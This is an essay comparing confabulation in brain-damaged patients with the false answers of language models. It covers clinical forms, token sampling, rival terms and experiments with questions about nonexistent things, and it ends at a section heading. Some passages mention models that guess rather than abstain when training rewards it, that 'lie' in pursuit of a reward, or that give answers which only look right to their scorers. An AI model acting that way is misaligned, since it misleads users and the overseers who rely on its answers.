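# Confabulation in people and in language models: how far the comparison holds

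## What confabulation is in patients, and how a language model produces an answer

Confabulation is a false or ill-grounded account that a person gives without meaning to deceive. Neurologists and psychiatrists have described it since the 1880s, mostly in patients with brain damage and severe memory loss. Since 2023, many writers have also used the word for the plausible statements that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, make up. Whether the word fits depends on what goes wrong in the patients and on how a model produces an answer.

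*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist hospitalized after an aneurysm burst on the anterior communicating artery, a small vessel that joins the arteries of the two frontal lobes. She was convinced that she worked at the clinic, and she repeatedly walked out of therapy sessions, believing she had patients to see. A young lawyer with limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of brain regions that serve memory, searched desperately for files she believed she needed in court. Both women held on to these beliefs even though they could see the hospital around them. Schnider notes that patients like these mostly act on something that was once true of them, usually a habit.

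People can easily mistake such stories for lies. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation* opens with a 73-year-old nursing-home resident whose aides called him "a liar and a troublemaker" because he made up stories about them. He too had suffered a ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery two years earlier, followed by prominent memory deficits.

### From pseudo-reminiscences to four forms

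The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff reported in 1889 that some of his amnesic patients, mostly chronic alcoholics, invented a fiction and kept repeating it. He called these false recollections pseudo-reminiscences. In the early 1900s, Karl Bonhoeffer, Arnold Pick and Carl Wernicke replaced his term with the German word *Konfabulationen*, from a Latin verb for chatting.

Bonhoeffer distinguished two forms of confabulation in 1901. Some patients invented an answer when a question exposed a gap in their memory, and this became known as confabulation of embarrassment. Others told stories, often fantastic ones, that went well beyond any need to cover a gap. The word "embarrassment" implies the gap-filling hypothesis, which holds that people confabulate to cover what they cannot remember. Later experiments have cast doubt on that hypothesis.

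Berlyne drew a similar distinction in 1972. His "momentary" confabulations had autobiographical content, were based on true memories and came only in reply to questions, whereas his "fantastic" ones were grandiose and came unprompted. In 1987 Michael Kopelman classified confabulations only by what triggered them, as provoked or spontaneous. He found that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome or Alzheimer's disease made errors in recalling a story that resembled those of healthy people tested after a long delay. Provoked confabulation might therefore be what normal remembering produces when the memory is weak. He suspected that spontaneous confabulation came from frontal damage combined with amnesia.

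By then, many authors used "spontaneous" only for stories that were also elaborate or grandiose, which mixed up what triggered a confabulation with its content and severity. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, dropped those extra descriptions and used action as the criterion. A patient who said he had a speech to give to parliament counted as a spontaneous confabulator only if he acted on it, for example by packing a suitcase. They measured provoked confabulation by counting intrusions, the false words that a patient adds when recalling a word list. Healthy people average about one intrusion across the whole test.

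Two of their 16 amnesic patients show how far the two measures can diverge. A 58-year-old woman produced no intrusions and was usually astonished to hear that she had learned a list. Yet one morning she packed her case and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed her little boy had not been fed, though all her children were adults. A 42-year-old woman produced 37 intrusions, but she knew where she was and what day it was, and never confabulated in conversation. If spontaneous confabulation were only a more severe form of provoked confabulation, the first woman should have produced many intrusions. The sample is small, but even one clear case like hers is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two kinds are degrees of a single disorder.

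Schnider later expanded the scheme to four forms. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) looked for all four in 29 amnesic patients.

| Form | What the patient does | Example | Older names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion in a memory test | Adds items that the list or story did not contain | A word left over from a different test, taken days before | Simple provoked confabulation |
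| Momentary | Says something false in conversation or in reply to a question | A woman explains why the hospital has to be in another city | Confabulation of embarrassment; provoked confabulation |
| Behaviourally spontaneous | Acts on the false idea, and is usually disoriented | A man sets out to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who visit him regularly | Spontaneous confabulation |
| Fantastic | Tells stories that conflict with common notions of reality | A man reports that soldiers landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him as a spy | Productive confabulation |

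Clinicians report momentary confabulation more often than any other form, and most studies concern it. The older term "provoked" is ambiguous because it has been used for both intrusions and momentary confabulations. Read broadly, it covers any false answer that a question or a memory test draws out. Nahum and colleagues found that intrusions were not associated with any of the other three forms, so a result from word lists is little evidence about a woman who leaves a therapy session to see her patients. They treat behaviourally spontaneous confabulation as a special case of the momentary form in which the patient is also confused about present reality. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, a philosophical paper, instead groups it with the fantastic form as patently false and bizarre. That description fits the psychiatrist's case badly, because her belief that patients are waiting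 for her is an ordinary one held at the wrong time.

Researchers also disagree about where the damage lies, partly because they count different patients. For the behaviourally spontaneous form, Schnider lists ruptured aneurysms of the anterior communicating artery, head injury and encephalitis as the usual causes today. The classic cause is Korsakoff's syndrome, which follows a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) and often accompanies alcoholism. Leaving aside dementia and acute confusion, he places every localised lesion in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes above the eyes, or in regions directly connected with it. Broader counts give more varied results. Caetano, Pinho and colleagues (2023), in *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, cite a review in which 81 per cent of confabulators had prefrontal damage, and *A neurophenomenological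 model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports that damage to any of more than 20 brain areas can lead to confabulation. Much of the disagreement disappears once the forms are separated, because momentary confabulation, which makes up a large part of the wider literature, is not closely tied to particular brain areas.

### False memory, false speech or poor grounds

In the oldest definitions, confabulation is a fault of memory. Berlyne defined it as "falsification of memory occurring in clear consciousness in association with an organically derived amnesia". This fits Korsakoff's patients but leaves out people with Anton's syndrome, who are blind from brain damage and insist they can see, and people who deny that one side of their body is paralysed. Neurologists have long said that these people confabulate, though their memory is typically sound.

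Definitions based on false speech include these patients because they cover what a person says, whether or not it came from memory. Gianfranco Dalla Barba's definition is partly similar. It covers statements or actions that are unintentionally incongruous with the person's history, background, and present and future situation, but he still classifies confabulation as a distortion of memory.

The philosopher William Hirstein defines confabulation by how well a claim is supported rather than by whether it is true. On his account, a confabulator makes an ill-grounded claim and does not realise that it is ill-grounded. A reviewer of his book *Brain Fiction* writes that confabulators "don't know that they don't know what they claim". Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, agrees, though she grants, as she did in earlier work with Cox, that researchers disagree about which faults all confabulations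 share. She argues against using falsehood as the test because a person without access to the evidence may still say something true by accident. Suppose an amnesic patient says that she had toast for breakfast, has no memory of the meal, and happens to be right. Her answer has the same origin as her false answer about lunch, so it would be odd to classify the two differently just because one happens to be true. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* also rejects equating confabulation with false memory, because a confabulation can represent reality accurately.

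Healthy people also often make claims on poor grounds, so a definition based on poor grounds includes them. In the study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that Bortolotti discusses, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to take the one furthest to the right and then credited its texture or colour, though their memory had not failed. Kopelman and other memory researchers have objected to grouping everyday errors with clinical confabulation without marking the difference. The objection is fair, because a shopper can usually be persuaded that they were mistaken, unlike the psychiatrist.

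The choice of definition also affects what we can conclude about language models. A definition that requires false memories of lived events excludes them whatever the evidence. If any false statement counts, then so does every incorrect sentence from a chatbot, including misprints. If confabulation means making claims on poor grounds, we still have to decide what would count as good grounds for a model's answer.

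### Which memory, and which step of remembering

Psychologists separate episodic memory, which holds events from one's own life with their time and place, from semantic memory, which holds general knowledge. Psychiatric Times gives "I ate fish for dinner today" as an example of the first and "rectangles have 4 sides" as an example of the second. Patients confabulate more about episodic memories. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, called C, who had an IQ of 90, not far below the 101 his doctors estimated he had before the illness. When he was asked questions designed to bring out confabulations, most of those he produced were about episodes in his life, and he produced no unusual number about general knowledge. The factual questions that people use to test language models, such as those about a date, an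 author or a capital city, would be semantic questions for a person, the kind on which C did comparatively well.

Remembering also has stages. The brain encodes an experience, consolidates the trace and later retrieves it, and a failure at any stage can produce a wrong answer. Free recall ("tell me the words on the list") tests storage and search together. Recognition ("have you seen this picture before?") needs much less search, so it comes closer to testing storage alone. Schnider and colleagues gave their patients recognition tests of 120 items, in which certain items reappeared after about 20 others, too many to hold in short-term memory. All the patients had failed at free recall, but some had normal storage on these tests. One woman with a small stroke deep in the right hemisphere stored new information normally but still confabulated a great deal.

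Confabulations about old memories are also hard to explain by a fault in encoding. According to Psychiatric Times, a man who had a stroke two years ago may be as likely to confabulate about his army days as about this morning's breakfast. A fault in encoding could affect his memory of breakfast, but hardly the memories he formed before the stroke. Most current theories therefore attribute confabulation to a fault in retrieval, or in some process that checks the retrieved memories, and they disagree about which.

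### How a language model works

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words. The model computes these probabilities with a neural network, a very long calculation with adjustable constants called weights. Large models have billions of weights.

Engineers set the weights in a stage called pretraining. They run the network over a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code, and at each position they compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. An optimisation procedure then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and the process repeats an immense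 number of times. Learning grammar lowers the penalty, and so does learning facts, since "Paris" nearly always follows "the capital of France is". The penalty depends only on what the text contains, not on whether it is true.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can reproduce from its weights alone. Pretraining does not store documents for the model to look up, although some models can reproduce passages word for word. The other source of information is the context, which is all the text the network has as input while it generates an answer: the user's question, the developer's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents that a user or a search tool has added. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed during a conversation and only the context grows.

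Straight after pretraining, a model only continues text, and may follow a question with five more questions. Post-training teaches it to answer. Developers train it further on examples of good replies, then have people or other programs score its outputs and adjust the weights to make high-scoring kinds of reply more probable. The scoring also affects abstention, or declining to answer. If scorers rate an honest "I don't know" above a wrong guess, abstention becomes more probable. If they give it no more credit than a wrong guess, guessing earns a higher score on average, because some guesses are right.

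Take the question "In which year did Bonhoeffer distinguish two forms of confabulation?" The chat program adds its instructions, cuts the text into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through many layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on the numbers at earlier positions, so that the end of the prompt comes to carry information about "year", "Bonhoeffer" and "confabulation" together. The last layer gives every token *i* in the vocabulary a score zᵢ, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

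pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user chooses. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose "Bonhoeffer" has a probability of 0.6 as the first token of the reply, "In" has 0.3, and "I", which might lead into "I don't know", has 0.05 (all the figures in this example are invented). The program draws "Bonhoeffer" and adds it to the context. The network runs again, and after several more rounds the text reads "Bonhoeffer distinguished them in 19".

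Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, three continuations now have probabilities of 0.5 for "01", 0.3 for "04" and 0.2 for "06". At a temperature of 0.5, the gaps widen and the probabilities become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. At a temperature close to zero, the program picks "01" almost every time. The right answer is 1901, but Nahum and colleagues date Bonhoeffer's phrase "out of embarrassment" to 1904, so a model trained on this literature would have processed his name beside both dates. If the program draws "04", the reply is false but reads exactly like the true one.

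Many recent models generate reasoning before the reply, using the same token-by-token loop. This reasoning can include a search request, and the program then adds the results to the context. If the search returned the passage in Psychiatric Times that gives the date, the model would probably assign nearly all of the probability to "01", and the answer would no longer depend on parametric knowledge alone.

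## How the word came to be used for language models, and what its rivals are

Neural-network researchers used the word "confabulation" long before ChatGPT. Engineers train some networks to store a set of patterns and recall a whole pattern from a fragment. Sometimes such a network settles instead into a stable pattern that it never learned, which researchers called a confabulation. In the 1990s Stephen Thaler treated these false memories as a source of new ideas. He simulated damage to a network to produce them, used other networks to pick out the useful ones, and in 1997 obtained a patent on a device that generated "useful information".

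Robert Hecht-Nielsen used "confabulation" in a different sense in 2005, for the step in which a system selects the concept to expect next in a given context, whether or not the result is correct. This nearly describes next-token prediction, but the writers who applied the word to chatbots took it from psychology and psychiatry.

Bloggers were applying the word "confabulation" to language models soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *LLMs Confabulate, Just Like Us*, posted in February 2023, argued that language models confabulate all the time, because they produce text without comparing it with reality. It reserved "hallucination" for output that turns out to be wrong. In March, *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (Beren, 2023) called "confabulation" the perfect existing word for made-up answers. It compared the model to an amnesic patient who invents a plausible story about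 an event instead of admitting that he does not know.

Later writers often credit the word to the journalist Benj Edwards, who proposed it in the technology magazine Ars Technica that April. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) quotes him calling the term "similarly imperfect" but preferring it because "there's a creative gap-filling principle at work". Edwards defined confabulation as the brain convincingly filling a gap in someone's memory, with no intent to deceive. His widely quoted argument for the word therefore relies on the gap-filling hypothesis, a disputed account of confabulation in patients.

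Medical and official writers then took up the word. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued for it in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, published in *PLOS Digital Health*. In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used "confabulation" as the name of a risk in its generative AI companion to the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) set out the parallels with psychiatric symptoms in detail in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*

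Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used both "hallucinations" and "confabulations" in a Toronto talk when answering the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts that neural networks understand language. According to Marcus's transcription in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Hinton said that hallucinations or confabulations "are exactly what people do" and that "we do it all the time".

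### The case for the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Smith and colleagues object that language models have no sensory experiences and so cannot mistake false ones for real. The model instead makes something up. Benning (2023), in *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors*, adds that these errors do not come from misperceiving the user's prompt. A chatbot may correctly process a request for court cases and still invent one.

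De Boer and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for programs such as Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke into its transcripts, particularly when the recording is silent or the speech unclear. They think the word suits these errors because the output departs from a sound signal, while "confabulation" suits the inventions of text models. They add that Whisper does not hear anything either, so the likeness is only one of function. The distinction is sensible and counts against using "hallucination" for text models, but it does not favour "confabulation" over "error" or "fabrication", which do not imply perception either.

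Advocates also value the word because it implies no intent to deceive. This is much more informative about a patient, who could have lied, than about a program that may be unable to intend anything.

A further argument is that confabulations are coherent, as chatbots' inventions usually are. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this claim in *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*. They define confabulation as an impulse to turn the available information into a self-consistent story even when details are missing, and regard it as a resource people use to make sense of things. To look for it, they trained a classifier that scores how much a passage resembles a story, from 0 to 1, and ran it on three dialogue datasets that separate hallucinated from truthful replies.

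Hallucinated replies scored higher on average in all three collections. The gap was widest in FaithDial, at 0.620 against 0.518, but people wrote the original replies in that collection. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated replies, the averages were 0.655 and 0.638, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. More story-like replies were also more coherent, but the fitted model had a pseudo-R² of only 0.004, so how story-like a reply is barely predicts how coherent it is. These results fit the everyday observation that invented answers read smoothly, but they are weak evidence that language models have a storytelling impulse.

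The word also applies to healthy people. Sui and colleagues cite research finding that ordinary remembering involves some confabulation and that people without any disorder unintentionally fictionalise details of a story. On this view, calling an error a confabulation does not imply that the system that made it is defective, which is close to Hinton's point.

Marcus thinks the comparison gives false comfort. His short explainer, *Humans versus Machines*, lists reasons why people say untrue things: they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. He argues that language models go wrong through a different process. They statistically reconstruct likely words, which produces their true statements as well as their false ones. Even perfect training data would leave some errors. He warns AI builders not to console themselves with "something that superficially looks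 like human errors", because human mistakes do nothing to fix the models.

Marcus also wrote that these models never check facts, which is too strong for current products that search for documents before answering. His warning does not depend on that claim, because two systems can make similar mistakes for different reasons, and a remedy for one may then not help the other. De Boer and colleagues favour the word but agree that the causes differ. They place the similarity mainly in observable behaviour and call the underlying mechanisms "fundamentally different".

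Smith and colleagues extend the comparison to the brain's hemispheres. They note that confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere, and they liken a language model to a left hemisphere working without the right, fluent but overconfident. In their analogy, a human who reviews the model's output supplies what the right hemisphere would have added. The anatomy is doubtful, because the orbitofrontal damage that Schnider describes is not specific to one hemisphere. Human review may be good advice whether or not the analogy holds.

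They also suggest that the false details likely arise because the output is probabilistic. Randomness cannot be the whole explanation, because a program can still give the same false answer every time at a temperature near zero.

### Three senses in current use

Writers who agree on the word "confabulation" apply it to different errors. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the risk NIST identifies as systems generating and confidently presenting "erroneous or false content". By this definition, any confident falsehood counts, whatever caused it. Many papers on language processing use the word just as broadly, and Sui and colleagues found that they often use "confabulation" and "hallucination" interchangeably.

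A narrower sense of the word covers only what a model makes up when it lacks knowledge. One definition that Sui and colleagues collected describes a model that "seemingly fills gaps" in its information with plausible words. De Boer and colleagues likewise exclude errors that a model has learned from its training data. They call a model that repeats such an error "simply misinformed", like a person who read a wrong date in a textbook.

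*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in Nature in 2024, uses the word in its narrowest sense, for answers that are "both wrong and arbitrary". Arbitrary means that irrelevant details can change the answer, such as the random seed, the number that sets the program's random draws. For example, when a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions, it sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. The paper excludes consistent errors that come from bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. It argues that grouping these mechanisms together is unhelpful. Its proposed detection method compares the meanings of repeated answers and addresses only the arbitrary errors.

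The choice of sense changes which errors count:

| Error | Any confident falsehood | Invention where knowledge is missing | Wrong and arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common misconception, learned from the training data and repeated every time | Yes | No | No |
| An invented reference that changes with each attempt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An invented reference that stays the same on every attempt | Yes | Yes | No |
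| A wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly on other attempts | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

The unclear entry shows why missing knowledge is hard to use as a test. If a model names the right drug target in some of its answers, its weights hold some information about the fact, but nobody has settled how much would count as knowing it. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a technical paper from 2026, joins the two narrower senses by treating inconsistent answers as a result of insufficient knowledge. That will often be right, but the invented reference that never changes shows that a model can lack knowledge and still answer consistently.

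De Boer and colleagues stretch their own definition in another direction. They include trick questions, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, among the conditions that lead to confabulation. People and language models may both answer "two", though Noah built the Ark. Someone who makes this mistake usually knows the story, so nothing is missing from memory.

Arbitrariness is easier to measure, because researchers can ask a model the same question again and see whether the answer changes. Defining confabulation this way also moves the word furthest from its clinical meaning. The fixed stories of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome would not count as confabulations under the definition in Nature. A model can also have a low rate of confabulation in this sense and still make many confident, consistent errors.

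### Hallucination and fabrication

The best argument for "hallucination" is that people already understand it. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* notes that the Cambridge Dictionary made it word of the year. Pantsar and Fabry find the term in philosophy journals, medical papers, the New York Times and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Even Smith and colleagues concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less evocative.

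The forum post *Hallucination vs Confabulation* quotes a survey by Ziwei Ji and colleagues that traces the older term, "hallucination", to computer vision. Researchers in that field used it approvingly, for instance when a program filled in missing parts of an image or raised its resolution. In language generation, the word later came to mean a fault. Its meaning in AI is now largely a matter of convention, just as "virus" in computing does not imply a living thing. Replacing it would split the literature between two terms and would not reduce the number of false answers.

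Critics reply that this metaphor is not as harmless as "virus". Pantsar and Fabry cite Østergaard and Nielbo, who called it imprecise and "highly stigmatizing" towards people with mental illness. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its report that the term may encourage people to treat the model as human and to misunderstand how it learns, but still uses it. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive, since "hallucination" sounds less damaging than "mistake". The complaint about stigma does not clearly favour "confabulation", which Sui and colleagues describe as more neutral, because that word also names a symptom that people with dementia and brain injuries have.

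"Fabrication" is not a term from psychiatry. It describes the output as something made up, which suits the errors that do most harm in scholarship and law, such as references to articles that nobody wrote. Supporters of "confabulation" already use the word to explain their own term. De Boer and colleagues define confabulations as "fabricated yet plausible constructions", and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* gives "fabrication" as another name for the same thing in short question-answering tasks. But in ordinary English the word suggests dishonesty, as when a scientist fabricates data, and Sui and colleagues prefer "confabulation" partly for that reason. "Fabrication" also fits poorly when a model gets one digit of a date wrong, because little has been made up.

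### Bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the bullshitter from the liar. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. A student who has not done the reading and tries to sound knowledgeable in a seminar is bullshitting in this sense, even if some of his remarks are correct.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT fits this description. Pantsar and Fabry treat this account as the most developed version of the thesis. It distinguishes hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which is not.

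"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit because it is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it has some, its design directs them at producing text that resembles human writing, not at accuracy. The paper acknowledges that a rock is also indifferent to the truth, but a rock, unlike ChatGPT, does not produce sentences that look like claims about the world.

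The argument for hard bullshit is more speculative. It draws on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. On this view, ChatGPT's task is to pass for a normal conversational partner, and so to mislead readers about what it is.

This thesis has an advantage over "hallucination" and "confabulation" because it applies to true answers as well as false ones. The same sampling process can produce either, as the example of Bonhoeffer's date showed. A word reserved for errors may suggest that the program works differently inside when it gets something wrong.

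Pantsar and Fabry reject both versions. They argue that even soft bullshit presupposes a speaker who has an agenda and engages in an activity, and that ChatGPT has no agenda. They also argue that the hard version changes the subject from having intentions to our ability to ascribe them, and from the chatbot's output to its developers' aims. They find no evidence that the developers intend to deceive.

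Their objection to the hard version is convincing. Their objection to the soft version is less convincing, because a speaker with no agenda also has no intention to mislead anyone about it. A better objection is that developers can train a system to be accurate by rewarding correct answers and honest abstention, and Pantsar and Fabry list factual accuracy among the aims of fine-tuning. A system trained this way is not indifferent to truth as a careless student is, at least where the people or programs scoring it can tell right from wrong. Where they cannot, the training rewards answers that only look right, and the charge of indifference regains much of its force.

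### No mental term at all

Pantsar and Fabry would drop all three metaphors and call the output "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". The software usually runs as its programmers intended, so they do not regard these mistakes as bugs. More likely, training failed to pick up the patterns that a correct answer needed, and some such failures are inevitable with so much varied data.

Their argument uses the theory of conceptual metaphor that George Lakoff and Mark Johnson introduced in 1980. A metaphor maps parts of a familiar domain, the source, onto a less familiar one, the target. When someone says "I'm a little rusty today", the source is machinery and the target is the mind. A metaphor succeeds if understanding the source helps us understand the target.

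Pantsar and Fabry describe three ways in which this can fail, and say that the list may be incomplete:

- The source may be too unlike the target. "Snakes are just big worms" leaves out that a snake can kill.
- Nobody may know a workable mapping between the two. Their example is "mathematics is poetry".
- The source itself may be unclear. "Life is hell" explains little, because accounts of hell differ and most people understand life better.

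They argue that "hallucination" fails in all three ways, because researchers disagree about what hallucinations are, chatbots have no conscious perception, and producing language is a kind of action that does not correspond to perceiving. They raise two of the three objections to "confabulation", an unclear source and too little similarity.

The clinical definitions of confabulation have also been called unclear. Researchers apply the word not only to patients but also to young children, hypnotised adults and volunteers in experiments on decision-making. Pantsar and Fabry doubt that any general definition can be specific enough to be useful. They accept that a writer could avoid the problem by using the word only for false memories, but chatbots have no personal past to misremember.

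One reply is that Hirstein defines confabulation by the poor grounds for a claim, which does not require a memory of lived events. Pantsar and Fabry mention his distinction between mnemonic, linguistic and epistemic concepts of confabulation, but the only narrower sense they test is the mnemonic one. Benning had already argued from grounds, saying that models build sentences from statistical relationships among words instead of from facts. This reply does not settle the matter, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to realise, or fail to realise, that a claim is poorly supported. It does show that a term with several meanings can still be useful if its users state which one they mean, as the paper in Nature did.

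The objection about purpose is more serious. Pantsar and Fabry report an emerging consensus that people confabulate largely to make sense of themselves and of events that matter to them, usually without knowing it, and that confabulation is rooted in social life. For example, a man who explains a choice he does not understand is giving an account of himself to someone else. Nothing suggests that a chatbot is doing the same when it gets a date wrong, so in their view the two processes differ in the most important respect.

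This fits some human confabulations much better than others. An intrusion in a word-list test hardly helps a patient make sense of her life, yet clinicians count it as a confabulation. If meaning-making were essential to confabulation, intrusions would no longer count, and perhaps some momentary confabulations wouldn't either. If it is only common, its absence in chatbots does not rule out using the word for them. The objection does apply to inferring a shared purpose from the shared word, as Sui and colleagues come close to doing when they write of a "narrative impulse" in the model.

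Plain words can also be too broad. "Wrong" covers learned misconceptions, arbitrary guesses and failures of arithmetic, which call for different remedies. But a plain description can be precise, and "wrong and arbitrary" identifies the narrow sense without a psychiatric term. A technical term is shorter, but it brings clinical associations.

### Whether the label changes what users believe

Pantsar and Fabry argue that the choice of word matters because metaphors guide how people think about a new subject, and some readers will take "ChatGPT confabulates" literally. Most people know that a thermostat has no desires, but they may be less sure about a program that apologises when they correct it. A user who credits it with understanding or feelings may trust its advice on painful personal matters. Smith and colleagues also worry about treating models as human, but they draw the opposite conclusion,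 arguing that a more accurate metaphor gives people a sounder basis for trust.

Vannacci (2026) applies the point to medicine in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter in the journal NEJM AI. Vannacci prefers "confabulation" to "hallucination", proposes separating ordinary from delusional confabulation, and claims in the subtitle that the choice of words shapes clinical trust.

In April 2023, the software developer Simon Willison argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that warning people bluntly mattered more than settling the debate over terminology. "Lie" implies an intent that the program may not have, but it makes clear that the answers need checking.

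Philosophical argument cannot settle these positions, because they make predictions about behaviour. Researchers could test them directly by showing several groups the same mistaken answers, describing the answers to each group with a different word, and recording how often people check the chatbot's next answer. If Willison is right, "lie" should prompt the most checking even though it is the least accurate description. If Pantsar and Fabry are right, people who read "factually incorrect" should be less inclined than the others to think the program has a mind.

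## Whether people and models fill gaps when asked about things that do not exist

When Benj Edwards argued for the word "confabulation", he assumed that patients invent answers to cover what they cannot remember. Researchers can test this gap-filling hypothesis by asking patients about something that does not exist. Nobody can remember a princess who never lived, so a patient who describes her must be making the description up. Since 2025, several groups have asked language models similar questions.

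### Princess Lolita and the water-cove

In an early test of gap filling in 1977, Mercer and colleagues used very hard questions about real things, which most healthy people answered with "I don't know". In a second session, the examiner returned to the questions a patient had failed and falsely claimed that the patient had answered them the first time but the examiner had forgotten to write the answers down. Patients who confabulated a lot gave no more answers under this pressure than patients who confabulated little. But Mercer and colleagues had to assume that the patients did not know the answers, and the trick may have measured how suggestible they were.

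Schnider and colleagues avoided both problems in their 1996 study. Half of their 30 questions concerned real people, places and unusual words, such as "Who is Prince Charles?" and "What is a gazelle?" The other 15 concerned things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", "Where is Premont?" and "What is a water-cove?" The examiner told patients only to answer as well as they could. Each patient's score was the number of fake questions they answered.

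Schnider and colleagues asked people questions about things that do not exist. Twelve healthy people answered 0.8 of these questions on average, ten amnesic patients who did not act on their confabulations answered 1.1, and five who did act on them answered 3.2. A sixth such patient did not take the test. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and patients with more intrusions did not answer significantly more of the questions. Schnider and colleagues concluded that an indiscriminate desire to fill gaps is not a common cause of either kind of confabulation.

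With only five patients in one group, a non-significant result is weak evidence that the groups are alike, especially when one average is almost three times another. The individual scores are more informative. Two of the five patients answered no fake questions, so the published mean, median and range are only possible if the five scored 0, 0, 1, 7 and 8. The woman who packed her case because she believed her little boy had not been fed scored 1, though the team considered her confabulations the most severe. A 45-year-old man with a head injury, who asked to use a doctor's telephone to arrange that afternoon's deer hunt and produced 26 intrusions, scored 0. The woman with 37 intrusions who never confabulated in conversation answered six fake questions, twice as many as any healthy person did.

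A person can evidently confabulate floridly without filling gaps. The man with the deer hunt had nothing to say about Princess Lolita, as he should have if patients confabulated because they could not leave a question unanswered. The two patients who scored 7 and 8 may well fill gaps.

Schnider and colleagues offer a different explanation for intrusions. Patients who added more false words to the word list also recalled more of the real words after a delay (correlation 0.76) and did better on a test of verbal fluency. A patient who searches a weak memory broadly may bring up more words, both real and false. On this account, intrusions are a side effect of trying hard to remember, and the patient is not hiding anything. The idea remains tentative because Nahum and colleagues later found no link between intrusions and any memory or fluency measure they used.

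### A link that depends largely on one man

Nahum and colleagues used nearly the same 30 questions in 2012, including the fake question "Where is Bleumont?", and their results supported the hypothesis more. They measured momentary confabulation with a questionnaire by Gianfranco Dalla Barba, which covers a patient's own life, orientation in time and place, and general knowledge. Patients who gave more false answers on the questionnaire also answered more fake questions, with a correlation of 0.69. When the team left out the general-knowledge questions, the correlation was still 0.59.

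They found no such link for the behaviourally spontaneous form. Patients who acted on their confabulations answered an average of 1.0 fake questions and the others 0.4, a difference that was not significant. As in 1996, though, the patients who acted had the higher average, and the group was small.

Nahum and colleagues conclude that some momentary confabulations reflect a tendency, "conscious or not", to fill gaps in memory. This conclusion looks weak given their figures for individual patients. Of the 25 patients who heard the fake questions, only five answered any. All 15 patients who took both tests gave false answers to Dalla Barba's questions, but 11 of them answered none of the fake questions.

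The correlation also depends heavily on the 34-year-old man who said that soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter. He scored highest on both tests, giving 21 false answers on the questionnaire and answering five fake questions. Without him, the correlation recalculated from the published scores falls from 0.69 to about 0.30, which is not significant with 14 patients. He had severe and wide-ranging cognitive problems after a cardiac arrest, so his readiness to answer could have had many causes.

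Difficulty switching between tasks predicted momentary confabulation better than fake answers did. Nahum and colleagues measured this difficulty with the trail-making test, in which a person first joins numbers in order and then alternates between numbers and letters. The extra time patients needed to alternate correlated at 0.86 with their false answers. The same man's scores may inflate this correlation too, since he took 405 seconds to alternate and 85 seconds to join the numbers alone.

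Even a solid correlation would not explain why patients fill gaps. Nahum and colleagues mention that patients may want to avoid embarrassment or embellish an uncomfortable illness. They also mention Arnold Pick's 1921 suggestion that the brain fills holes in memory automatically, much as it fills the blind spot in vision. Of these explanations, only Pick's requires no motive, so only his could be applied to a language model without first showing that the model has motives.

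### Questions that deserve "I don't know"

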